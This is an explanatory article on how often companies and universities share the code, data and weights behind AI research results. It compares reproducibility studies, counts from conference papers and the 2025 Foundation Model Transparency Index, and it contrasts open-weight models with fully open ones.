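# Code and data sharing in industry AI research, and the policies meant to increase it

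## What does it mean to share the code and data behind an AI result?

Code and data sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) research means giving others the software and datasets behind a published result so that they can check it and build on it. Academic researchers are expected to do this. Companies, which now build almost all of the largest AI models, often do not, and conferences, journals and governments have tried or proposed policies to increase sharing. Whether those policies require too much or too little depends partly on what there is to share.

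Most modern AI systems are built with machine learning. Researchers have a program adjust a large set of numbers, called weights, until its answers on a collection of examples are mostly right, instead of writing out rules themselves. This process is called training, and it produces a model. The researchers then score the model on examples that were not used in training. They publish that score as their result, usually alongside the scores of rival methods.

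### One study and what it takes to rerun it

Suppose a team wants a model that can identify a tomato plant's disease from a photograph of a leaf. The team collects 50,000 photographs, has plant pathologists label them, and trains a model on most of them. It reports that the model identified the right disease in 92% of the photographs held back for testing, compared with 88% for the best earlier method. A second team wants to check this result.

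Reproducing a result from a model trained on photographs of leaves, for example, takes two kinds of code. Method code implements the new technique. Experiment code prepares the photographs, runs the new technique and competing ones, and computes the scores. Teams sometimes release only the method code, which leaves outsiders guessing how the team ran the comparison behind its claim. Together, the two kinds include the training code, which turns data into a trained model. An outsider who has only the code that runs the finished model can use it on new leaves but cannot retrace how the team made it.

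In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues set out to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. In five cases, they found code for the method but not for the experiments. Among studies that had released some code, messy, incomplete or poorly documented code was not associated with failure to reproduce the results.

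Vagueness about data was a bigger problem. The second team needs the same version of the photographs and labels, because dataset owners correct and extend them. It also needs the split, meaning which photographs the first team used for training, for choosing between variants of the model, and for the final test. If it draws its own test set, it may pick easier photographs or ones the model has already trained on. Of the twenty kinds of problem that Gundersen and colleagues logged, the two most strongly associated with failure were a mismatch between the dataset in the article and the one online, and an undescribed split. That ranking is rough because there were so few studies.

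Results can also depend on how the data was prepared. The tomato team, for example, may have thrown out blurred photographs and cropped the rest. In psychology, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reported on 64 recent articles in one leading journal. Independent teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data.

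The result also depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a step the program takes at each adjustment and how many times it goes through the photographs. Chance plays a part too, since the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) cites an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs produced models with test accuracies from 9% to 99%. A single reported score of 92% therefore means little unless the team also reports how much the score varies between runs. The make of the chips and the versions of the software libraries can also change results, usually by less, but a small change is enough to reverse a narrow win.

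Last, the second team could ask for the weights. With these and the code to run the model, it could recheck the 92% score in an afternoon without any training. That would confirm the score, but not that the method produces such a model when somebody else applies it, which is the claim other researchers want to build on.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) checked conference papers for seven items: open code, open datasets, data splits, pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the method), hardware, software and experimental setup. They did not include model weights. The proportion of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Each missing item makes a result harder for a second team to reproduce in a particular way, but no single item is necessary for every paper, and a paper with all seven may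 still fail to reproduce.

### Three degrees of reproducibility

Reproducibility is the ability of an independent team to reach the same result from what the original team made available. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) divided it into three degrees, according to how much the independent team reuses from the original team.

| Degree | What the second team takes over | What it makes for itself | What agreement supports |
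|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment reproducible | Description, code and data | Nothing; it reruns the study | The reported numbers do come from this code and this data |
| Data reproducible | Description and data | New code | The result does not hang on one team's programming |
| Method reproducible | Description only | New code and new data | The method works beyond the original dataset |

For the tomato study, the lowest degree means that a second team reruns the original team's scripts on the original photographs. The middle degree means that the second team writes its own software from the published description and uses the same photographs. The highest degree means that it writes its own software and photographs other tomatoes, perhaps in another country. When the original team shares more, the check is easier but supports a narrower conclusion.

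Code sharing matters even though the most informative test of a result doesn't require the original code. The computer scientist Chris Drummond came close to the opposite view in 2009, when he held that a rerun with the original materials can only catch fraud. But a rerun can also catch honest mistakes, such as a programming slip or a wrongly copied number. Having the code also seems to make a result easier to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies for which they had both code and data, but five of the fifteen for which they had data alone. The samples are tiny, and researchers who release code may be more careful in general, but the gap is wide. The original code also helps explain failures. When new code on new photographs scores 80%, the method may be weak or the new programmers may have made an error, and without the original code nobody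 can easily tell which.

"The same result" can also mean different things. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, distinguished between identical outputs (every leaf gets the same label as before), different outputs that lead to the same conclusion under the same analysis, and the same conclusion reached through a different analysis. In AI, the second standard is usually the sensible one. By that standard, a score of 91.6% instead of 92% still reproduces the result if the new method clearly beats the old one.

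Labels for types of reproducibility vary across the literature. In the 2018 scheme, R1 means a rerun with everything supplied, but in Gundersen's later scheme it means a study that works only from a written description. Many other authors, including the US National Academies, use "reproducibility" only for recomputing a result and "replicability" for when a new study confirms an earlier one.

### Sharing, disclosure and controlled access

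Sharing code or data means giving it to others so that they can use it. If the tomato team puts its photographs online for download, it shares them. If it keeps the files but publishes a page on where it took the photographs and how many show each disease, that is disclosure. If it lets two outside scientists examine the files on its own computers, under an agreement not to copy them, that is controlled access.

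A company can do all of these at once with different parts of one model, so the question "is it open?" often gets a muddled answer. When Meta released its Llama 3 language models in 2024, it let people download the weights, which is sharing. It also described in a long technical paper how it had gathered and filtered the training text, which is disclosure, but it did not release the text. Llama 3 is thus an open-weight model. Outsiders can run and adapt it, but they cannot rerun its training. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its OLMo language model in this form the same year. In the terms of the tomato study, OLMo's users have what they need to attempt the lowest degree of reproducibility, provided they can pay for the computing.

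Controlled access suits material that the owner will not or cannot publish. In 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release. The institutes published their findings, while Anthropic kept the model's weights. Selling the use of a model over the internet is different, because customers receive answers but no means of examining how the company produced them.

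### Where the expectation of sharing comes from

The norm of sharing research is older than computing. Its classic statement is Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), an essay on the unwritten rules scientists expect each other to follow. Merton called one of these rules "communism" (the quotation marks are his), meaning common ownership. Findings come out of collaboration and "are assigned to the community", and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Since recognition depends on publication, ambition mostly leads scientists to publish, as duty requires. Merton's example of a rule-breaker is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues could admire his talent and modesty and still think he had withheld something he owed them.

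Merton also doubted that scientists are more honest than other people, and thought they commit little fraud because fellow experts can test their claims. That argument extends the norm of sharing from findings to code and data, because when a finding is the output of a program, experts can test little of it from a prose description of the program. Geophysicists reached this conclusion early. According to Gundersen and Kjensmo, Jon Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach proposed in 1992 to distribute research on CD-ROM, with a button attached to every figure to recompute it.

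The replication crisis turned code and data sharing from a specialists' cause into a general one. Researchers in several sciences discovered that many published results do not hold up when someone repeats the study, and this is still a problem. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new evidence and confirmed about half, with effects typically less than half the original size. Much of this has nothing to do with sharing, because small samples and the habit of publishing only positive findings would produce it even if all authors shared their code and data.

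Sharing code and data directly affects whether others can recompute the original numbers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, sought the data behind 600 papers and obtained the original data for only about a quarter. They came at least close to the published figures for nearly nine in ten papers when they had both data and code, about seven in ten when they had the original data but no code, and fewer than four in ten when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. Shared files also let language models check more papers than a human team could. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles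 or their appendices. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial.

Research funders have also pushed for sharing. *The Rise of Open Science* (Cao, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) lists a European Commission proposal to reward researchers for sharing knowledge, a White House package of policies and funding for open research, and a call from the US National Science Foundation for policies and investment to make science easier to reproduce. Promises alone had not worked well. In one study the paper cites, researchers requested the data behind 204 papers that offered it on request, and received it in 44% of cases. But funders' leverage comes from their money, so it doesn't extend to companies that pay for their own research.

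### How company research came under the same norm

Merton called the scientific norm of sharing findings incompatible with treating technology as private property, and cited an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." On that view, a company that keeps a method secret doesn't break the norm, because it never joined the scientific community.

In AI, companies did join. They set up laboratories on the academic model, hired professors and new PhDs, and sent their papers to the same peer-reviewed conferences as universities, such as NeurIPS and ICML. Eastwood, in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school on work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that papers with company co-authors had nearly doubled since 2000. A company that publishes this way gets the recognition that Merton described as the scientist's only property,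 and it is hard to see why it should have the recognition without the obligation. Some industry scientists have said as much. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling Elon Musk in 2024, "To qualify as science a piece of research must be correct and reproducible." But Houssard's own comparison of AI papers and their code found that company and university researchers still work by rather different norms.

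Companies also wrote much of the software that the whole field relies on. PyTorch began at Meta and TensorFlow at Google. Both are libraries that handle the routine parts of training, so the tomato team can write a few hundred lines of code where it would otherwise need many thousands. Both are also open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code. University researchers use them everywhere, and the training code that academic groups release very often runs on one of the two. These tools are fully shared, and the field would have moved more slowly without them. But a company can share a general tool with everyone while keeping the data, settings and training code for any given model private.

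## Do company researchers share less than academics in the papers they publish?

The main AI conferences are the fairest place to compare companies with universities, because researchers from both submit papers there under the same rules. In the 2010s, company researchers shared less code and data than academics did, but the gap has narrowed a great deal. Academics still release code more often, while company authors now do as well or better on several other parts of the documentation. The overall share of papers that come with code is less certain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 20% to 69%.

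### The early counts

An early large study, published in 2016, found that papers with company involvement were less likely to have source code that others could get and build into a running program, probably because the company partners treated the code as intellectual property. Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting of the University of Arizona covered 601 papers on computer systems, a field that includes operating systems and databases, so their result bears on AI only by analogy. They did not check whether the programs reproduced the published results. According to AcaWiki's *Repeatability in computer systems research*, a summary of the study, the team got and built the code within half an hour for 32% of papers and with more time for 48%. The figure reached 54% when the team also accepted the authors' word that the code would build. Public funding made no difference.

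One of the study's rules may have widened the gap. On their project website, *Repeatability in Computer Science* (University of Arizona), Collberg and Proebsting explain that they recorded code as unavailable whenever its authors asked them to sign a licence or a non-disclosure agreement. Companies presumably ask for this more often than universities do. The rule is defensible, since such an offer is controlled access and not sharing, but it groups companies that offered their code under conditions with those that refused outright. One reason university authors gave for not supplying code was that the only student who knew where it was had left.

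The first systematic figures for AI came from Gundersen and Kjensmo. They examined 400 papers, 100 from each of four meetings held between 2013 and 2016 by AAAI and IJCAI, two long-running general AI conferences. Of the 325 papers that reported experiments, about 8% shared the code for their method and 6% shared the code for their experiments. Gundersen later cited the 6% figure in an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, as a sign that AI had not escaped the reproducibility crisis.

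In 2019, Gundersen sorted the same 325 papers by the authors' employers. Academics alone wrote 268 of them, academics and outside partners wrote 47 together, and companies alone wrote only ten. Ten papers were too few to analyze separately, so he pooled them with the 47 collaborations and compared the 57 with the academic papers. Academics shared the training data in 61% of their papers, compared with 40% for the pooled group. They shared method code in 9%, compared with 5%, and experiment code in 6%, compared with 5%. Academics did better on 15 of the 16 items he checked and tied on the other.

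Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only three were statistically significant: those in sharing training data, describing the hardware and explicitly stating a hypothesis. The difference in sharing method code was not significant. Five per cent of the 57 papers, or three papers, shared it, so two more company papers with code would have closed the gap. Five companies accounted for more than half of the pooled group, with Microsoft and IBM alone accounting for about half, and eight of the collaborations were with government bodies or private research institutes, not companies.

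The pooled group was eight times as likely to provide training data as code. Gundersen had thought that companies might guard their data more closely, because a model is largely only as good as its training data. He suspected that some companies were testing their methods on other people's public datasets, and so sharing neither their code nor any data of their own. He did not check this, but the same problem affects the larger counts that came later.

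Coakley and colleagues later covered all the papers from three of these four meetings, not just a sample. Few papers from either group had open code: 10.9% of academic papers and 9.9% of papers with a company author. The difference in code sharing was therefore probably closer to one percentage point than four. Academic papers also had open datasets slightly more often (67.9% against 63.3%), but company papers more often described how they had split their data (34.2% against 28.5%).

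### The comparison across 56,800 papers

Reading papers by hand limits a study to a few hundred. Coakley and colleagues instead gave a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of every paper published from 2014 to 2024 at AAAI, IJCAI and the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each paper and quoted the passage that supported each answer. The researchers then excluded purely theoretical papers, which left 52,328.

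The model marked a paper as having open code if the text linked to a repository (an online folder of program files) or stated that the authors were releasing the code or had attached it. Promises to release code later or send it on request did not count. On this measure, open code rose from 13% of papers in 2014 to 69% in 2024, while the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. In 2024, 27% of papers used open data without providing code, about 5% provided code without using open data, and 4% did neither.

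Coakley and colleagues compared the percentages for academic and company papers on each of their seven items, at each of five conferences, in each of eleven years. This gave 378 comparisons (IJCAI did not meet in 2014). Academic papers had the higher percentage in 177, company papers in 200, and one was a tie. A fair coin tossed 377 times will land heads 200 or more times about one time in eight, so the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a systematic difference. But academic papers led in most comparisons from 2014 to 2017, and company papers have led in most since 2018.

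This is good evidence against the view that company papers are generally worse documented, but weaker evidence that the two groups share equally. Counting wins gives a lead of a tenth of a percentage point the same weight as a lead of twenty points, and it gives ICLR in 2014, with 38 papers, the same weight as NeurIPS in 2024, with 4,035. The comparisons are also not really independent, because many of the same laboratories submit papers to the same conferences year after year.

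A bigger problem is that the tally combines items on which academics lead with items on which companies lead, so the overall score comes out even. Academics were ahead on open code in about 45 of 54 comparisons, each covering one conference in one year, which would be very unlikely if both groups had the same chance of leading. They were also ahead at all five conferences in 2024. Company papers led nearly everywhere on describing data splits, and in recent years they usually led on open datasets too. Coakley and colleagues report who was ahead in each recent comparison but not by how much, so the academic lead on code could be anything from trivial to substantial.

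The company lead on open data may also not reflect more sharing. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as using open data if it released a dataset or used a well-known public one. A company paper that tests a new method on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, therefore counts even if it releases no data. This measure is reasonable for someone who wants to rerun the experiment, because the data is available to download. But it doesn't separate sharing data from using data that others have shared.

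Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industry research if at least one author has a company affiliation, even if the rest work at universities. They chose this definition because their hand-checked test set contained only 11 papers written entirely by company staff, too few to tell whether the language model could recognise such papers reliably. Collaborations therefore probably make up much of the industry group. If university co-authors tend to put the code online themselves, including these collaborations would hide a gap between universities and companies working alone.

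Which papers companies publish at conferences may also affect the comparison. The share of papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and those that companies still publish may be the ones whose code and data they have the least reason to keep private. The comparison covers only published work, so it cannot test this.

### Why estimates for the same conferences differ so much

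The language model read each paper but did not follow its links. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, did follow links. They collected 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. Their software extracted the web addresses in each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's code. The software then tried to download the repository, and the model checked its contents.

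The software found a likely code link in 83% of the 8,967 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. It could download a repository for 62%, and 49% had a repository with code for training or running the model. About 45% had training code, and 20% provided the model's weights.

Some of the loss comes from bad links and some from the software, which sometimes mistook a link to somebody else's tool for the paper's own code. The 83% is probably too high for another reason. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, which is too sudden to be a change of habit. The most likely cause is that the conference began to print a standard checklist, with its own links, inside every paper. The fall from 62% to 49% is more informative, because it comes largely from repositories that exist but contain little more than a short introductory file.

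Two other studies looked at the same three conferences in the same year. Seo and colleagues, in *Paper2Code* (2025), searched the papers' abstracts for links to GitHub, the most popular code-hosting site, and found them in 19.5%. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) used a crawl for repository links that found 3,474 repositories, equivalent to about 39% of the accepted papers.

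| Study | What counts as sharing code | Share of 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* | A GitHub link in the abstract | 20% |
| *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* | A repository that a crawl of the papers' links turns up | about 39% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | A repository that downloads and contains code | 49% |
| Coakley and colleagues | A link or a statement of release anywhere in the paper's text | 69% |

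The same paper can count as sharing code in one study but not in another. Suppose a NeurIPS paper links to its repository only in a footnote on page six, and the repository holds a single file with the words "code coming soon". Coakley and colleagues would count that paper as sharing code. Seo and colleagues would not, because the link is missing from the abstract. Hicsonmez and colleagues would download the repository, find nothing useful and leave the paper out. Now suppose another paper has all its code attached as a compressed file on the conference's website. Coakley and colleagues would count it if the paper mentions the file, but Hicsonmez and colleagues would miss it because they looked only for web addresses.

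The 20% figure is therefore the least useful of the four as a measure of sharing, since most authors who release code do not say so in the abstract. The other figures have errors in known directions. Coakley and colleagues checked their model by hand on 160 randomly chosen papers. It had marked 81 as having open code, of which 72 did, and it missed two others. If it made the same mistakes on the 2024 papers, the true figure by their own definition would be about 63%, not 69%. They also left out theoretical papers, which are less likely to need code. Leaving those papers out of the 49% figure would raise it by about three points at most. Hicsonmez and colleagues think their software slightly overestimated the number of papers with code, but it also missed the attached files. The share of 2024 papers with real, obtainable code at these conferences is probably between 50% and 65%.

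The share of papers with code also depends on when it is counted. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Pineau and colleagues reported that 40% of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2019 had code at submission, while 74.4% of accepted papers had it in their final version. At ICML 2019, the figure rose from 36% to 67%. Better papers may have been more likely both to include code and to be accepted, but many authors also wait until a paper is accepted before they release anything.

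Authors can overstate how often they share code. Several conferences on language processing have authors fill in a form about their paper, and *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), by Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, analyses the answers. For 47.5% of accepted papers, authors reported that they had linked to their code. After allowing for the rate of false answers, the researchers thought the true figure might be 32.8%.

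These errors affect the comparison between companies and universities only if they are more common in one group. If company authors linked to empty repositories more often, for instance, counting links would overstate how much they share. Hicsonmez and colleagues did not record authors' employers, so their data cannot show whether this happens. The nearest evidence comes from Houssard, who studied about 9,250 papers with code from a website that indexed papers alongside their repositories. Company repositories included documentation and worked examples more often than academic ones did. Among 100 popular repositories of each type, those with a company author had about 29 main contributors on average, against 17 for the academic ones. The two groups maintained their code about equally well, and academics were a little quicker to answer users' questions. So company code, once released, is if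 anything easier to use. But every paper in the collection had code, so the study cannot show how often companies release it.

Hicsonmez and colleagues write that companies usually compromise by releasing the weights and the code that runs the finished model but keeping the training code, while the research community expects academics to release everything. Counts that record only whether a paper has open code treat both cases the same, although only the full release lets outsiders retrace the training. Nobody has yet measured, across the main conferences, how often company and university authors release training code.

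### Whether sharing fell in 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that code sharing fell markedly in 2025 at every conference they studied, but their counts support a more modest claim. The percentages below are shares of all accepted papers. CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS met in both years.

| Conference | Training or running code, 2024 | Training or running code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
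|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICLR | 52% | 51% | 49% | 45% |
| ICML | 44% | 44% | 40% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

At the four annual conferences combined, the share of papers with some kind of code stayed at about 48%, while the share with training code fell from 45% to 40%. At ICCV, which meets every other year, the share with some kind of code fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025, and the share with training code fell from 46% to 35%.

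Part of this fall may not be real. Hicsonmez and colleagues seem to have gathered their data around January 2026, only weeks after NeurIPS 2025 and a few months after ICCV. Researchers had had years to fill the empty repositories for their 2021 papers, but many had not yet done so for their newest ones. Repeating the count in 2027 would show how many did so later. The NeurIPS figures also contain an odd jump. Among repositories with some code, the share without training code rose from 7% to 26% in a single year. A change in how the language model classified the files could explain this just as well as a change in what researchers released.

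The figures suggest that the long rise in code sharing has stopped, at least for now. Coakley and colleagues, whose data ends in 2024, had already noticed that progress was slowing. If the fall in training code is real, it probably isn't because more authors are adopting the companies' compromise of releasing only what others need to run the model. That would be expected to raise the share of papers with weights, which also fell, from 22% to 20% at the four annual conferences.

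### Outside the main AI conferences

The comparison is different in medicine, where the most valuable data is in hospital records. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) examined 2,610 papers on AI for healthcare from 2018 to 2024, 528 from three specialist conferences and the rest from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Unlike Coakley and colleagues, Wu and colleagues separated papers written entirely by company staff from collaborations. Company papers shared code slightly less often than academic papers or collaborations did, which fits the academic lead at the main AI conferences. But they mentioned public datasets more often than either group. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because they classed research hospitals as academic, and hospitals have private patient records to work with, while companies often have to use public data. If so, the companies'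 higher rate has little to do with willingness to share data.

Their methods were crude, as they acknowledge. They counted a paper as sharing code if its main text mentioned GitHub or one of three similar services, even if the link led to somebody else's software. When they checked 30 papers by hand, the method was right for 26. They identified employers from keywords and email addresses, and their rules counted any address ending in .org as industry, though many charities and hospitals use one. Their list of company names also included RIKEN, a public research institute in Japan. Because the gap is small and the data are this noisy, the finding on code is weak evidence by itself, and it carries some weight only because it agrees with the much larger count.

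Sharing varies much more by field than by employer. Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and that only about a quarter of them used a well-known public dataset, compared with 60% to 70% at the specialist conferences. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) covered 3,967 medical articles on models that estimate things such as a patient's risk of developing a disease, and found that 482 of them, or 12%, shared their code. The share was 29% among articles that cited TRIPOD+AI, a recent set of reporting guidelines for such models, and 11% among those that cited the older version. Researchers who follow the newest guidelines may simply be more careful. Both figures are far below the rate at the main AI conferences, so a company paper at NeurIPS is much more likely to come with code than a university paper in a medical journal.

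## How much do companies disclose about their largest models?

Companies disclose far less about their largest models than about the work in their conference papers. Most release no training code, and very few describe their training data in any detail. Several let anyone download the weights but publish little about how they made the model. A widely quoted transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies it covered changed.

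### Training code for notable models

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and its staff select some as notable by hand, using criteria such as whether a model advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or is widely cited. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them (92%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one.

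Of the 95 notable models, developers withheld the training code for 80 and released it as open source for four. The code for the other 11 had a restrictive licence or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none released. By 2023, most notable models came without training code, and the gap has widened since.

The list favours record-setting models, which few universities can now afford to train, and it counts a company once for every notable model it releases. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 44% of the 2025 list, so their habits weigh heavily in the total. The trend since 2020 may have arisen because companies became more secretive, or because they replaced universities, which were always more likely to share code. Stanford HAI reports that companies' share of notable models grew steadily over the decade, but it doesn't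 separate the two causes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their most expensive models. Epoch can often estimate the computing power used to train a model from the hardware, but outsiders have no comparable way to work out what data a company used.

The most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's computers. Of the 95 notable models, 45 were released this way. Stanford HAI calls this "controlled access", and customers receive only the model's answers. The second most common way was to publish the weights without restrictions on their use. Only four models had open-source training code, so most of these open-weight models must have been released without it.

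### How the Transparency Index scores companies

Training code is only one of the things a company can disclose about a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and gives one point for each yes. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a broad range of data, that can serve as the basis for many products. The index scores each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into making the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use.

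Seven companies filled in reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could respond to their provisional scores with corrections or new information, and their replies raised the average score by nearly ten points. The index leaves out some of the largest developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part.

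Most of the questions measure disclosure rather than sharing. All of them count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies do, as for releasing its training code. The total score is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders could reproduce a model, and the individual answers are more useful.

| What the question asks | Companies with a yes, out of 13 |
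|---|---|
| Does the company publish scores from tests of the model's abilities? | 12 |
| Does it publish the code and prompts needed to rerun those tests? | 2 |
| Can anyone download the weights? | 5 |
| Does it state the size of the training data? | 5 |
| Does it name its main sources of licensed data? | 1 |
| Does it release code to train and run the model? | 1 |
| Does it disclose how far the test questions overlap with the training data? | 0 |

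A model that was trained on the test questions may answer them from memory. Twelve companies publish test scores, but none gives outsiders enough information to rule this out.

IBM is the only company that releases training code and the only one that names its licensed data sources. It scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, with full marks on the 34 questions about how it made its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three points each on those questions, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none.

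IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, but IBM's model is small, so it may have had less to lose by being open. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the main training run. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most of it.

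Granite's full marks on data don't make it a fully open model. The index gives a point if a third party has direct access to the training data, so controlled access for one outside body would be enough.

### What explains the fall from 58 to 40

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, though the last is often quoted as 40. Stanford HAI presents the 2025 drop as a sign that AI companies became less transparent. The scores only partly support this, because both the companies and the questions changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

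Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 indexes, and their average score fell by about six points, from about 55 to about 49. The other eleven points of the overall seventeen-point drop come from the change in which developers were scored. Five developers, with an average score of about 63, left the index after 2024. One was BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which had the top score of 85. The four newcomers scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), and 14 each (xAI and Midjourney), according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

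Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. They often raised the standard. A company could once earn a point for a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed exactly what it had disclosed in 2024 could therefore lose points. A few rules became easier to meet. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them.

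Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did for 2025. This probably lowered scores considerably, because much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in their reports. Mistral, whose score fell the most (37 points), submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

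Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta submitted a report for 2025 and still fell by 29 points to 31. OpenAI also submitted one and fell by 14. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored much higher than before. The index gives good evidence that most companies disclose little about how they make their flagship models, and weaker evidence that the typical company disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers flagship models that are no longer the newest, so it can't show whether companies have since changed how much they disclose.

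### Open weights and fully open models

The five companies that released the weights of their flagship models scored higher on average than the eight that did not. That lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and each scored below OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, which kept their weights private. On the five questions about the properties of the training data, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned one point, for disclosing the size of the data. Outsiders can run Llama 4 or Qwen 3 on their own machines, but Meta and Alibaba do not disclose the mix of languages or subjects in the training data.

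This pattern seems to have lasted. An August 2026 analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. The ten points that Mozilla lists beside this finding come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data. The data recipe comes from its separate 2024 definition for AI, which requires developers to describe their data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

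Developers can thus share strong models without sharing what others would need to reproduce them. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on one independent index were closed and the next four were open-weight. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader.

Some models are fully open. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, the successor to the model described in the first section. It published the weights, training data and code, along with copies of the model saved during training, which let researchers study how the model changed as it learned. According to Stanford HAI, a later version, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. It may have done worse on many other benchmarks, but the result suggests that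 a fully open model can be capable.

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre also released Apertus, a language model that they had trained on a public supercomputer. According to Mozilla, the project released the model's weights, data and training code. Olmo 3 and Apertus are both far larger than anything in a typical conference paper, but neither comes from a company. Companies have released small models with nearly as much disclosure. For example, Hugging Face published the weights, data mixture and training settings of its SmolLM3 in 2025.

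These releases show that a developer can make the whole process public. Doing the same could be harder for OpenAI or Google, whose models are larger and are trained on licensed material and users' conversations that the companies may have no right to publish.

### How leading companies turned to secrecy

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and a table of the text collections used in training, with their sizes. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, is about a hundred pages long and gives many test scores, but it leaves out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

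Other companies became more guarded about research papers as well as products. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. For a decade, companies had attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Semafor linked the change to ChatGPT, which had set off a race to sell products based on the latest research.

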